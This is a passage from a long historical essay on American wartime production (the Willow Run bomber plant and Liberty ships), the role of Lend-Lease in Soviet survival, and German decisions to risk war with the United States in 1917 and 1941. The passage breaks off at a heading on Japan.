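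These shares cannot be added up neatly, because the idle workers and the new plants depended on each other. A welder who was out of work in 1940, for example, produced nothing for the war until someone built the shipyard.

### Willow Run

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the California factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building the B-24, a four-engined bomber. Consolidated built its aircraft largely by hand, fitting parts to one another. Sorensen proposed making the bombers like cars, from identical parts on a moving line, at a rate of one an hour.

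Work on the site at Willow Run, near Detroit, began in April 1941. The government paid for the plant and Ford ran it. Ford completed the first bomber it had built entirely itself in September 1942, twenty months after Sorensen's visit. By the end of the year there were only 56, and newspapers joked about whether the plant would ever run.

Ford had underestimated the differences between a car and a bomber. It made expensive steel dies for parts that the Army kept redesigning as it learned from combat. Ford also struggled to find and keep workers, because the plant stood in open country with too little housing, and many recruits soon left or joined the forces. Women made up 38 per cent of the workforce after a year.

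The Army Air Forces eventually agreed to freeze designs for long production runs and send finished aircraft to separate centres for modification. Willow Run's monthly output rose from about 30 bombers in January 1943 to about 365 in December, and to more than 400 in the best months of 1944. The plant built some 6,800 complete B-24s and parts for nearly 1,900 more, close to half of all those made.

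Willow Run reached the promised rate about three years after the decision. That was soon enough for the bombing of Germany in 1944, but too late to help an ally in danger in 1941 or 1942. A faster result elsewhere seems unlikely, because Ford was an experienced manufacturer, had government money and was not being bombed.

### Liberty ships and the tonnage balance

American yards met the need for cargo ships mainly by building the Liberty ship, a slow, plain vessel of about 10,800 deadweight tons adapted from a British design.

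The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the laying of its keel in April 1941 to delivery. The average had fallen to 105 days by July 1942 and to just over 50 within another year, and it later reached about 40. Labour per ship fell from about 1.1 million hours for the early ships to about 500,000 by 1944. In November 1942 a yard in California launched a ship in under five days, but it had prepared large parts of the ship beforehand and did so mainly for publicity.

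Yards saved time by building whole sections on the ground and lifting them into place, and by welding plates instead of riveting them. Welders were quicker to train than riveters. Economists have often used the Liberty ship as a textbook case of *learning by doing*, in which workers and managers become more productive through repetition. Peter Thompson re-examined the records in 2001 and found that much of the apparent learning came from new cranes and other equipment. A small part came from hurried work, and some hulls cracked.

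The table compares American shipbuilding with shipping losses. Sinkings are usually measured in gross tons, a unit of a ship's internal volume, but *Industrial Mobilization* gives new ships in deadweight tons. The table therefore converts three deadweight tons to two gross tons, roughly the ratio for a Liberty ship.

| | Liberty ships delivered | American merchant ships built (million gross tons) | Allied and neutral ships lost (million gross tons) |
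|---|---|---|---|
| July 1940 to December 1941 | 7 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 1942 | 597 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1943 | 1,238 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| 1944 | 722 | 9.5 | 1.0 |

British yards added about 1.3 million gross tons in 1942 and 1.2 million in 1943. The Allies still lost more shipping than they built in 1942. British dry-cargo imports fell that year to about 23 million tons, less than half the pre-war level, and the country ran down its stocks. In 1943 Allied shipping grew by more than ten million tons.

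Shipping losses fell in 1943 because Allied forces, mostly British and Canadian, defeated the submarines in the Atlantic that spring with escorts, long-range aircraft and codebreaking. Even if they had failed and the Allies had lost as much shipping in 1943 as in 1942, new building would still have exceeded losses by more than five million tons. Drowned crews and lost cargoes would have been harder to replace than ships, and an invasion of France would have been hard to supply. But Germany could no longer have won simply by sinking ships faster than the Allies built them, mainly because American yards were building so many. Among the examples of American production, merchant shipping has the best claim to have been decisive.

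### Did the war make industry more efficient?

Falling hours per ship and per bomber suggest that war made American industry more efficient. Field thinks the opposite happened in manufacturing as a whole. He measures *total factor productivity*, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

growth in productivity = growth in output − 0.7 × growth in labour − 0.3 × growth in capital

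The weights roughly match the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that productivity fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944. Between 1941 and 1948, both of which he regards as economically peacetime years, it fell by 1.4 per cent a year. It had risen by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941.

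Field's main explanation is the sudden change in what firms made. Experience in making cars was of limited use for making aircraft, and most of what firms learned about aircraft was useless once the orders stopped. Shortages made things worse, because firms hoarded materials and production lines stood idle for lack of parts.

The wartime productivity figures depend on assumptions about prices. The B-29, a later and larger bomber, cost on average about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, and each B-29 represented three times as much output. If it was worth only two, part of the extra cost was inflation, and productivity was lower. No market could settle the question, and government statisticians during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this difficulty, so it is more reliable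 than his estimates for the war years.

Ilzetzki measures output in aircraft instead of dollars, using monthly records of the labour hours that went into each model at 61 plants. The Army gave more orders to plants that were already efficient, so comparing busy plants with quiet ones would reveal little about whether demand raised productivity. Ilzetzki therefore looks at changes in demand for a whole class of aircraft, such as bombers or transports, because those changes followed from military strategy. When demand for a plant's type of aircraft rose by 1 per cent, its output per hour rose by about a third of 1 per cent within a year.

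The gains were greatest in plants already working near their limits, as the published version, Ilzetzki (2024), also reports. A plant with spare machines can increase output by hiring workers, but a full one has to change its methods. The busiest plants went from making aircraft almost by hand to using assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. Between 1942 and 1945, hours and floor space in the industry grew about two and a half times, while the number of aircraft delivered grew three and a half times.

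Both findings can be true, because a factory can get much better at making one model while the economy as a whole loses by switching from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Ilzetzki studies the industry with the longest production runs and the most official attention, so his results may not hold for all of manufacturing. Field's findings seem the better guide to what the economy lost by mobilizing, and Ilzetzki's to why output kept rising after 1942, when few idle workers were left.

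### Business and the state

Arthur Herman and Mark Wilson disagree about who deserves the credit. Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) credits industrialists, especially William Knudsen of General Motors, who organized early rearmament, and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. In his account, they succeeded because the government mostly let them decide how to produce. Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) emphasizes public money and control. The government owned much of the new plant, audited its contractors, renegotiated their profits and seized some factories whose managers or workers would not cooperate. Wilson argues that business leaders then ran a successful publicity campaign to present the result as a triumph of private enterprise.

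Wilson has the stronger case on finance. Private firms would not have built most of these factories for themselves, and Willow Run and Kaiser's shipyards both depended on public money. The government also held down profits. Ilzetzki notes that most aircraft makers earned lower profit margins during the war than before or after it.

Herman is more convincing about production itself. Washington had no staff who could lay out an engine plant, and its own record was uneven. Some officials approved factories that could never have got enough raw materials, and others switched locomotive works to making tanks when the railways needed locomotives. The government could buy the services of Ford and General Motors, which it could not have created in 1940.

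### Did it depend on the Depression?

The Depression had left millions of Americans unemployed just when the country's allies needed arms. If the United States could help only because of that coincidence, we can learn little from its example about outside reserves in general.

If the American economy had been at full employment in 1940, total output that year would have been about 12 per cent higher. Had output still reached its actual 1944 level, making the same weapons would have required cutting all other output by about a quarter from 1940, instead of the actual cut of about a sixth. This would have been unpopular, but Britain and the Soviet Union made deeper cuts. The slack left by the Depression reduced what Americans had to give up, but they could have produced the same weapons without it.

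It may have mattered more for politics. Until Pearl Harbor, Congress could vote for rearmament and Lend-Lease while voters' own living standards rose. A bill that denied them new cars and houses in March 1941 might well have failed. But the Depression also did harm by leaving firms with old machinery and a fear of building factories they could not use later.

Spare industrial capacity would have been easier to replace than time. Planners between the wars had expected mobilization to take about 18 months, according to Hacker, but it took several years. Eighteen months after Roosevelt's programme of May 1940, the United States had made only a small fraction of its eventual weapons, much as it had by the armistice of 1918. In the Second World War, however, those months passed before the country was fighting, and Britain and the Soviet Union were still in the war when the factories were ready.

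## American supplies and the survival of the Soviet Union, 1941–45

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, when many of the American factories that would later arm the Allies were still under construction. By the end of the year the Red Army had lost 20,500 tanks. The Germans had overrun land that produced 38 per cent of the Soviet Union's grain and 84 per cent of its sugar, and total Soviet output in 1942 was about a third lower than in 1940. Even so, the Soviet Union stopped the German army outside Moscow in December 1941 and destroyed a large part of it at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43.

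Soviet historians gave foreign supplies almost no credit for the victory in the east, while the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* credits American aid with making it possible. The two sides are partly discussing different things, because "victory" covers both Soviet survival in 1941–42 and the advance to Berlin in 1943–45. Most of the aid arrived during the advance.

### The supply routes

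German forces blocked the Baltic and the land routes from western Europe, so American supplies had to take much longer routes. The table shows the tonnage sent by each route over the whole war. Its main figures come from the historian Robert H. Jones, as cited on the web page *Lend-Lease*.

| Route | Million long tons | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific to the Soviet Far East | 8.2 | 47 |
| Persian Gulf and Iran | 4.2 | 24 |
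| North Atlantic to Murmansk and Archangel | 4.0 | 23 |
| Black Sea | 0.7 | 4 |
| Soviet Arctic ports | 0.5 | 3 |

The Pacific route was the safest, because the Soviet Union and Japan stayed at peace with each other until August 1945. Soviet ships could sail past Japan as long as they carried no weapons. Their cargo then had to cross Asia on the Trans-Siberian Railway.

The Arctic route was the shortest and the most dangerous. Harrison (2024), in *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945*, estimates that German attacks destroyed around a quarter of what the Arctic convoys carried. In July 1942 German aircraft and submarines sank 24 merchant ships from convoy PQ-17. The Allies sent only one more large convoy before mid-December.

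Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in August 1941, partly to secure its railway. But the ports and the line needed extensive work, and American troops did not arrive to help run them until late 1942. The Iranian route therefore had little capacity in the year the Soviet Union was in most danger. The German advance to Stalingrad also blocked the Volga, the natural route north for goods coming through Iran.

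Anastas Mikoyan, who ran Soviet foreign trade, reported to Stalin that 14.2 per cent of the American Lend-Lease cargo shipped in 1942 was sunk, but only 1.2 per cent of that shipped in 1943 (Mikoyan (1944), in *Report from Mikoyan to Stalin and Molotov regarding Lend-Lease shipments*).

Mikoyan gives the losses both in tons and as percentages of the cargo shipped. These figures imply shipments of about 2.2 million tons in 1942 and 4.7 million in 1943. Including the cargo he lists separately, such as goods bought for cash, about 9.3 million tons had left North America by 1 May 1944, out of about 17.5 million for the whole war. Nearly half of the tonnage therefore left after the Red Army had relieved Leningrad and retaken most of Ukraine.

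American shipments were far ahead of schedule by May 1944. The Foreign Economic Administration's *Status of the Soviet Aid Program as of May 31, 1944* (1944) puts that month's shipments from the United States and Canada at 578,000 tons, 52 per cent above the promised rate. This was more than a quarter of the Lend-Lease tonnage sent in all of 1942. All of the May shipments went by the Pacific and the Persian Gulf.

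### From tanks to trucks and tinned pork

In the autumn of 1941 the Soviet government mainly wanted weapons. At a conference in Moscow it asked Britain and the United States for 1,100 tanks and 400 aircraft a month, along with anti-aircraft guns, anti-tank weapons and 10,000 trucks. The two countries offered 500 tanks and 400 aircraft, according to *Tanks Worth Their Weight in Gold* (2023), a study of Soviet tank units by the specialist site Tank Archives.

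Soviet arms factories recovered during 1942, after workers had moved many of them east by rail. From 1943 most of the aid was vehicles, fuel, metals, machinery and food. The next table compares some American deliveries with Soviet supply. The quantities come from Harrison, and most of the comparisons come from the National WWII Museum.

| Goods | American deliveries | Compared with Soviet supply |
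|---|---|---|
| Trucks and other vehicles | 427,000 | Soviet factories made fewer than 200,000 during the war |
| Aviation fuel | – | More than half as much as the Soviet Union produced |
| Aluminium | – | 42 per cent of all Soviet supplies |
| Food | 4.5 million tons | 17 per cent of the Red Army's calories in early 1943, and half its fats |
| Aircraft | 15,000 | 12 per cent of the aircraft used, by the official Soviet account |

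The United States also sent 2.8 million tons of steel, almost 2,000 locomotives, 15 million pairs of boots and a complete Ford tyre factory.

In 1942 and 1943 food was the Soviet government's top request. The grain harvest had fallen from 95 million tons in 1940 to 29 million in 1942, and the potato harvest from 75 million tons to 23 million. In some places people were eating grass and roots. The American food went mostly to the army, which left more of the Soviet harvest for civilians. The 4.5 million tons of American food would have given each of some eleven million servicemen a little under 400 grams a day for three years. Much of it was meat, fat and other concentrated food, which the Soviet Union had lost the means to produce.

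### British tanks before Moscow

Little of the early help was American. Britain began sending supplies soon after the invasion, and Lytton (2012) finds that British aid before the Moscow conference was substantial and fairly quick. Some of the early supplies were traded rather than provided as aid in the later sense. By the end of October the Soviet Union had paid $41 million for American supplies, and Britain expected platinum, chrome ore and other raw materials in return for its own.

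British tanks made up an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the heavy and medium tanks in front of Moscow at the beginning of December 1941, the historian Alexander Hill reports in an article for HistoryNet. Hill used Soviet archives that opened after 1991 to challenge the view, once accepted by many Western historians, that foreign weapons were too few and too late to affect that year's battles.

Critics have faulted this percentage for leaving out light tanks. Hill himself writes that at the end of November the Red Army had 670 tanks on the fronts defending Moscow, only 205 of them heavy or medium. The rest were mostly small tanks such as the six-ton T-60.

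Tank Archives, which is sceptical of the case for British tanks, counts them from the records of the units that received them. The 146th Tank Brigade had 42 Valentines, the 138th Battalion had 21 British tanks, the 131st had 18 and the 136th had 12. The total is 93, and the British Military Mission in Moscow reported that about ninety had been in action by 9 December. The sceptics and Hill therefore agree closely on the number but differ over what to compare it with. Ninety-three tanks are 45 per cent of the heavy and medium force if the 205 already includes them and 31 per cent if it does not, but only 12 to 14 per cent of all the tanks.

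The British tanks were also less useful than their numbers suggest. All nine of the 136th Battalion's Valentines had broken down by 4 December. The British tanks' guns had no high-explosive shells, so they were of little use against infantry. In one battalion formed later in December, the Matilda crews had trained on their tanks for ten days and the Valentine crews not at all. Tanks took six to eight weeks to reach the front from the port, so most of those that landed in October missed the defensive part of the battle.

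The few that arrived were useful. Near Istra, west of Moscow, a company of Valentines helped a nearly surrounded Soviet division escape. Tank Archives points out that a crew without a Valentine would more likely have had a T-60 than a T-34, the best Soviet medium tank, with which critics often compare the Valentine. The T-60 got stuck in snow that the British tank could cross.

Hill claims only that the aid was more useful than historians had thought, not that it saved Moscow. This seems right, since the Red Army would probably have held the city without British tanks, though with heavier losses.

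American weapons contributed even less. No American tanks fought in the battle, and the main American contribution was a few dozen Tomahawk fighters. On 1 January 1942 the Soviet air defence force had 1,470 fighters, of which 39 were Tomahawks and 99 were British Hurricanes. After Pearl Harbor the United States unloaded some equipment bound for the Soviet Union and gave it to its own forces. The Soviet Union survived 1941 without the American reserve, except insofar as Britain could spare tanks because it expected American ones later.

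### The "4 per cent"

Mikoyan prepared his May 1944 report for the Soviet press, so the government was then willing to tell its own people that the United States had sent more than $5 billion of goods. After the war it was less open about this aid. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet economic planning, wrote in his *War Economy of the USSR* that Allied deliveries came to "only about 4 per cent" of domestic production. Bessmertny Barak, a Russian site that commemorates victims of Soviet repression, traces the later Soviet position on Lend-Lease to this book.

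Soviet authors later repeated the figure as the share of all Allied aid in the whole Soviet economy. Voznesensky had compared only deliveries of industrial goods with Soviet industrial output, which leaves out food, about a quarter of the American tonnage. He was also vague about the period, and may have meant either 1942 and 1943, before deliveries peaked, or the whole war.

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron, reviewing the book in 1948, identified two more distortions, which both make the aid look smaller.

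1. *The exchange rate.* To compare American goods with Soviet output, someone had to convert dollars into roubles. The official rate overvalued the rouble, so an American truck counted for fewer roubles than a similar Soviet one.
2. *Double counting.* Soviet statisticians added up the output of every factory. If a steelworks sold 40 roubles of steel to a plant that made a 100-rouble machine from it, they recorded 140 roubles of production. The same machine from America would have counted as 100.

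The Communist Party had good reason to prefer a low estimate of American aid, since the victory over Germany was one of its main claims to rule. Hill adds that the aid was awkward for Soviet propaganda because it was mostly free. Soviet writers could accuse the Americans of sending goods to spare their own soldiers, but not of making a profit.

The Russian government now gives the aid more credit, though it still sums it up in a single percentage. In a 2020 article for an American magazine, President Vladimir Putin called the aid significant and put it at about 7 per cent of Soviet military production. This comparison is a poor measure of aid that consisted largely of food, fuel and trucks.

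### Harrison's account of Soviet resources

A better comparison counts everything the Soviet Union could use, whatever its source, and values it all at the same prices. Harrison's estimates do this using 1937 costs. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces. Net imports in these years were almost entirely Allied aid. The last column is calculated from the others, which are in billions of roubles.

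| Year | GDP | Net imports | Total resources | Used for defence | Used for everything else | Net imports as a share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 253.9 | 0.0 | 253.9 | 43.9 | 210.0 | 0.0 |
| 1941 | 218.7 | 0.3 | 219.0 | 61.8 | 157.2 | 0.1 |
| 1942 | 166.7 | 7.8 | 174.5 | 101.4 | 73.1 | 4.7 |
| 1943 | 185.4 | 19.0 | 204.4 | 113.2 | 91.2 | 10.2 |
| 1944 | 220.3 | 22.9 | 243.2 | 117.2 | 126.0 | 10.4 |

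Aid was therefore small in 1942 and large afterwards. For 1942 and 1943 together it was 7.6 per cent of GDP, nearly twice Voznesensky's figure. In *Western aid for the Soviet Union during World War II*, Havlat also estimates aid at roughly 10 per cent of Soviet resources overall, and at between a third and a half for certain materials.

Harrison nevertheless thinks that the small flow of 1942 mattered more than the large flows that followed. That year the Red Army was retreating with too few weapons, civilians were starving and freezing, and the Soviet Union was using up its stocks and wearing out its machinery faster than it could replace them. The loss of 7.8 billion roubles would have fallen on people and armies already at their limit. The Red Army would have retreated faster and perhaps not stopped at Stalingrad, or more civilians would have died, or the economy would have decayed sooner.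 Harrison concludes that the war in the east would most likely have ended in 1943, which here means a Soviet defeat.

He is less definite about 1943 and 1944. By then the Soviet Union was winning by a clear margin, and without aid its advance would have slowed, with some risk of stalemate.

### Would the eastern war have ended in 1943?

Harrison admits that his answer involves some guesswork. His own table allows a rough test of how much.

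If the army had borne the whole loss in 1942, defence spending would have fallen by 8 per cent, to 93.6 billion roubles, still one and a half times the 1941 figure. If civilians had borne all of it, their share would have fallen by 11 per cent. If the government had divided the loss equally, defence spending would have fallen by 4 per cent and the civilian share by 5 per cent. Most countries at war could absorb cuts of this size, so Harrison's conclusion depends on the Soviet Union having no slack left.

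There is good evidence that Soviet civilians had almost nothing to spare. They were living on about a third of the resources that had gone to non-military uses in 1940, while the population under Soviet control had shrunk by much less. Factory workers needed food to go on making tanks, so cutting civilian supplies further would soon have reduced weapons output.

The army, by contrast, was still wasting much of what it received. In May 1942 it lost more than 200,000 men and hundreds of tanks in a badly planned offensive near Kharkov. With fewer weapons, Stalin might have attacked less often, leaving the Red Army in better condition when the main German offensive began in June. He might equally have ordered the same attacks with weaker forces. Still, a government short of weapons usually changes how it uses them, as Britain would have changed its spending in 1917 if it had run short of dollars.

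Timing also weakens Harrison's case for 1942. His 7.8 billion roubles cover the whole year, but the Red Army surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad in late November. Goods that landed in December, or were still on a train from Vladivostok, did nothing to stop the German advance. Not Even Past's *Lend-Lease* calls the aid little more than a trickle until after the battle.

The figures for 1943 are more favourable to him. Without aid, the Soviet Union would have had 185.4 billion roubles available that year. Keeping defence at its actual level would have left 72.2 billion for everything else, slightly less than in 1942. Hunger and the decay of machinery would have been as bad as in the first year, with more people to feed as the army recovered territory. Many people would already have been weakened by the first year. This is the most convincing reason to think that the Soviet Union might have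 collapsed or made a separate peace in 1943.

By 1944 the danger would have been much smaller. Soviet output alone could then have supported the same defence effort and left civilians with 103.1 billion roubles, more than they actually had in 1943. This calculation is optimistic because Soviet output would have been lower without American metals and machinery.

A Soviet defeat in 1943 seems a serious possibility without Allied aid, but "most likely" is too strong. Aid of 4.7 per cent of GDP can decide a war if the balance is close enough. If it was that close, though, many other things could also have decided the war, including Hitler's choice to advance on Stalingrad and the Caucasus oilfields at the same time.

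American aid alone is an even weaker explanation for the Soviet Union's survival. Over the whole war Britain sent about £300 million of aid, roughly a tenth of what the two countries supplied, but its share was much larger at the start. In July 1942 more than 16 per cent of the Red Army's 13,500 tanks were imported, and over half of those were British. If, for illustration, Britain supplied a quarter of all the aid in 1942, American aid would have been about 3.4 per cent of the resources the Soviet Union used that year. In 1943 American supply was far larger, and Britain could not have replaced it.

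### Could the Soviet Union have replaced American trucks and fuel?

Many historians argue that percentages of this kind are beside the point because some American goods had no substitute. An army without trucks cannot follow up a breakthrough, and an air force cannot fly without high-octane petrol, whatever fraction of national income these goods represent. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet losses in the advance would have been colossal without American vehicles, and that the country could not have fed its army without tinned American pork.

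Harrison argues instead that aid gave the Soviet government more to spend on all of its aims, so a shipment's effect depended on how the government used the resources that the shipment freed. Trucks are an example. Soviet factories made about 145,000 vehicles in 1940 and only about 35,000 in 1942, partly because the largest car works, at Gorky, had turned to building light tanks. If no American trucks had been on the way, the Gorky works would have had to build more trucks and fewer tanks, and the army would have relied more on horses and railways.

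This reasoning works best over a year or more. Within a few months a government cannot shift resources from growing potatoes to making aluminium, and one missing item can hold up everything that depends on it. Aircraft and the T-34's engine both needed aluminium. In July 1942 an aircraft factory received forty imported machine tools, which cost very little compared with the aircraft they made possible, and reached its planned output within two months.

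Metals, machine tools and certain foods are therefore the best examples of aid that was irreplaceable for Soviet survival in 1942. Trucks, the usual example, mostly arrived after Stalingrad. They help explain how the Red Army advanced from the Volga to Berlin in little more than two years. Without them, the war in the east would probably have lasted well into 1946 or ended with the front somewhere short of Germany.

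Soviet leaders also praised the aid at the time. At the Tehran conference in late 1943, Stalin reportedly told his allies that "without the machines we received through lend-lease, we would have lost the war". But he was a guest speaking to the donors, and he still wanted more from them. Khrushchev's testimony is worth more because he had nothing to gain from the United States when he dictated his memoirs in retirement, although he did have a grudge against Stalin. However, he was a political officer for most of the war and no better placed than a modern economist to judge what aid the country could have done without.

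The United States also gained from the arrangement. It was good at making complex machinery, refined fuel and processed food, while the Soviet Union produced many guns and had a large army already fighting the Germans. In Harrison's view, supplying Soviet soldiers with American trucks and rations was the most efficient way to fight the German army in 1942 and 1943. An American division would have needed years of preparation, a lot of shipping and a coast where it could land.

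### Aircraft and guns drawn west

The United States and Britain also helped the Soviet Union by fighting Germany themselves. Their bombing of German cities and industry did limited economic damage before late 1944, but it forced Germany to defend its own territory long before then.

Fighters made up a quarter of new German aircraft in 1939–40 and half in 1941–45, so Germany built fewer bombers for use at the front. From 1942 the eastern front had fewer German fighters than western Europe and Germany itself, and from September 1943 it also had fewer German aircraft of all types. By 1944 German industry was producing as much anti-aircraft equipment as it had produced armaments of all kinds in 1941. Many of the anti-aircraft guns were of the type the German army used most successfully against tanks.

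Harrison argues that this explains why the Red Army did not have to fight under German control of the air, and why Germany never bombed Soviet industry on a large scale. The first claim is persuasive for 1943 and after. The second has another explanation in his own account, that Hitler had lost faith in bombing factories after the campaign against Britain in 1940–41. Germany had no plan to attack the Soviet arms industry from the air even when most of its aircraft were in the east.

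American bombing diverted German fighters too late to explain the Soviet Union's survival in 1942. American heavy bombers flew their first raid from Britain that August and did not reach Germany until January 1943. British aircraft did most to keep German fighters in the west while the Red Army was retreating to the Volga. American bombers greatly increased the strain on the German air force in 1943 and 1944, when the German army was already losing ground. Havlat concludes that the Western Allies destroyed most of the German air force but only a small part of the German ground forces.

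### Where Germany spent its production and where its soldiers died

Phillips O'Brien takes this argument furthest in *How the War Was Won* (2015). He judges each campaign by how much German and Japanese equipment it consumed, and finds that most German war production went to the war in the air and at sea. Germany spent far more on aircraft, submarines and anti-aircraft defences than on tanks, which took only a small part of the total. A famous land battle might therefore destroy no more equipment than German factories could replace in weeks. The Western Allies destroyed large quantities of equipment, and their bombing and control of the sea stopped Germany from building or moving a great deal more. On this measure, Britain and the United States did most to defeat Germany.

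The usual argument against crediting Soviet survival to American supplies is that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany. The National WWII Museum gives an estimate that the Red Army inflicted about 70 per cent of German battle deaths, and other common estimates are higher. At the end of 1942 the Red Army faced 193 German divisions, while British and American forces in Africa faced four.

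Both measures are incomplete. O'Brien's measure treats a submarine as equivalent to the tanks Germany could have built for the same money, but German shipyards could not have switched quickly to building tanks in 1942, and Germany lacked the fuel to run many more of them. Some of the aircraft in his total also flew against the Red Army. Counting deaths errs in the opposite direction because it gives no weight to an anti-aircraft gun outside Berlin whose crew might survive the war, even though keeping that gun away from the front saved Soviet lives.

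Trained soldiers were nevertheless the resource Germany found hardest to replace. Its munitions output nearly tripled between 1941 and 1944, but it could not produce more men of military age, and most of the soldiers it lost died in the east. The Red Army had also stopped the German advance twice before the air war consumed much of Germany's output. O'Brien's figures are therefore better evidence about 1943–45 than about the earlier years. They help to explain why the German army kept retreating in that period although it had more weapons than ever.

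If the United States had stayed out of the European war, the Soviet Union would have had to fight without American bombing of Germany and the landings in France, as well as without American supplies. Germany could then have moved much of its air force and many of its guns east during 1943, when Soviet civilians were entering their second year of hunger. Even if the Red Army had held the Volga, it is hard to see how it could have reached Berlin.

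## Why American industrial strength did not deter Germany or Japan

The United States entered both world wars because another government chose to fight it or to accept that risk. In January 1917 Germany decided that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including American ones. In December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, and Germany then declared war on it. In each case the leaders had access to realistic estimates of American strength. They went ahead because they expected to win, or at least to secure their position, before the United States could use that strength.

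### Holtzendorff's five months

By late 1916 the German army command expected to lose a long war. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) reprints Ludendorff's memoirs, in which he recalled that he saw no hope of an enemy collapsing and thought German munitions factories could never catch up with the Allies.

On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the German Admiralty Staff, sent Hindenburg a plan to end the war by the following August, set out in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916).

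1. About 10.75 million gross tons of shipping supplied Britain, including some 3 million tons of neutral ships.
2. Submarines that attacked without warning would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months.
3. Fear would keep away two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons.
4. Britain would therefore lose 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent of the total.

Harvests had been poor in North America, so Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would take another 720,000 tons of shipping. Holtzendorff thought the British had neither the officials nor the discipline to ration food. He promised that they would ask for peace within five months if the campaign began by 1 February. A more limited campaign would cut shipping by only 18 per cent, which he thought too little to make them give in.

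He expected almost nothing from the United States in that time. He thought the Allies lacked the ships to bring over many American soldiers and that American money could not replace sunken ships. German crews had prepared to damage their own vessels in American ports so that the Allies could not use them. He also thought the Americans would not fight on alone once Britain had made peace.

Ludendorff counted on a decision within twelve months and did not take the navy's estimate of five literally. He expected the Americans to send five or six divisions in the first year and far more later. The navy reckoned that each soldier needed five tons of shipping, and that the Allies could not spare the 5 million tons needed for a million men. Ludendorff did not seriously fear American munitions output, because he believed American factories were already doing all they could for the Allies.

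Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, had given a Reichstag committee a better forecast in October. He said Americans had so far kept their lending to the Allies within narrow limits and could lend much more. American steel output was almost three times Germany's. The Allies had already shipped some 400,000 men to Salonika, in Greece, despite German submarines. If the submarines failed, he told the committee, "then we are lost". In January he added that if Americans ate a tenth less grain, they could free three months' supply for Britain.

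The Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January 1917. The day before, Hindenburg had said the army fully expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse", according to the notes to another translation of the memorandum (Holtzendorff, 1916, *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*).

The submarines did what Holtzendorff had promised. They sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. Only 225,000 American soldiers had landed in France by the end of 1917. The forecast failed because Britain could manage with much less shipping than Holtzendorff assumed. The government put grain ahead of other cargoes, and four ships a day could carry all the country needed. Farmers ploughed up grassland, and bakers saved about thirteen weeks' wheat flour by mixing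 in other grains. Britain could also draw on foreign ships. Convoys, which Holtzendorff had dismissed as easy targets, reduced the losses.

These savings eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, enough by Herwig's account to carry 1.3 million American soldiers. That is close to the German navy's estimate of five tons a man, but the navy had wrongly assumed that the Allies could not find the ships. Eighteen large German liners from American ports also carried nearly half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the American navy escorted.

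Germany's leaders also misjudged what would happen if they waited. They did not know that the Allies were within months of exhausting their dollars, and they did not foresee the Russian revolution that began in March. Ludendorff later admitted that the prospect of a Russian collapse would have changed the calculation. If Germany had held back its submarines until the summer, it might have faced a coalition without Russia and without much American credit.

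### Hitler's race against American production

The historian Adam Tooze argues that anti-Americanism, rather than anti-Bolshevism, is the key to Hitler's view of the world (James 2020, *harold james on tooze*). Hitler wanted Germans to live as well as Americans and believed this required land on an American scale, which he meant to take in eastern Europe. According to Tooze's *The wages of destruction*, Hitler fought the war to create a European empire strong enough to take on the United States.

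Fear of blockade gave Hitler another reason to invade the Soviet Union. During the First World War, weekly meat consumption in Germany fell from 1,050 grams a person to 135, by Herwig's figures. In 1940 Germany conquered most of western Europe, but the conquered countries had also relied on imported grain, animal feed and oil, which the British navy now kept out. Germany had gained factories but also more people to feed. The nearest large supplies were in the Soviet Union, and Germany could buy them only as long as Stalin was willing to sell.

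Tooze argues that Hitler invaded the Soviet Union partly to get the food and oil for a long war before American factories had armed both Britain and the United States. Hitler told General Alfred Jodl on 17 December 1940 that Germany had to settle its problems on the continent in 1941, because the United States would be able to intervene from 1942.

Yet the next day, according to his army adjutant, Gerhard Engel, Hitler hoped Britain would relent and did not believe the United States would enter the war. Nagorski, in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, quotes the entry, along with the armaments minister Albert Speer's remark that Hitler knew nothing about his enemies. Hitler had also wanted to conquer land in the east since the 1920s, long before American rearmament. Tooze's argument therefore better explains why he attacked in 1941, with Britain still undefeated, than why he attacked at all.

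When Hitler declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941, the Red Army was pushing his troops back from Moscow, so his timetable had failed. But he had less to lose from war with the United States than in 1940. American warships were escorting convoys and had orders to attack German submarines, and Lend-Lease was supplying his enemies. In his speech that day he cited American press reports of a plan to attack Germany by 1943. Japan's entry would keep American forces busy in the Pacific, and a new treaty bound Japan not to make a separate peace.

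Schmider, in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, interprets Germany's declaration of war on the United States as an opportunistic gamble, and rejects explanations of it as an admission of defeat or a gesture of solidarity with Japan. The timing fits this reading well, because Hitler could expect about a year in which his submarines would be free to attack American shipping and few American troops would reach Europe. He had no serious plan for defeating the United States after that.

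### Japan's oil and the American fleet

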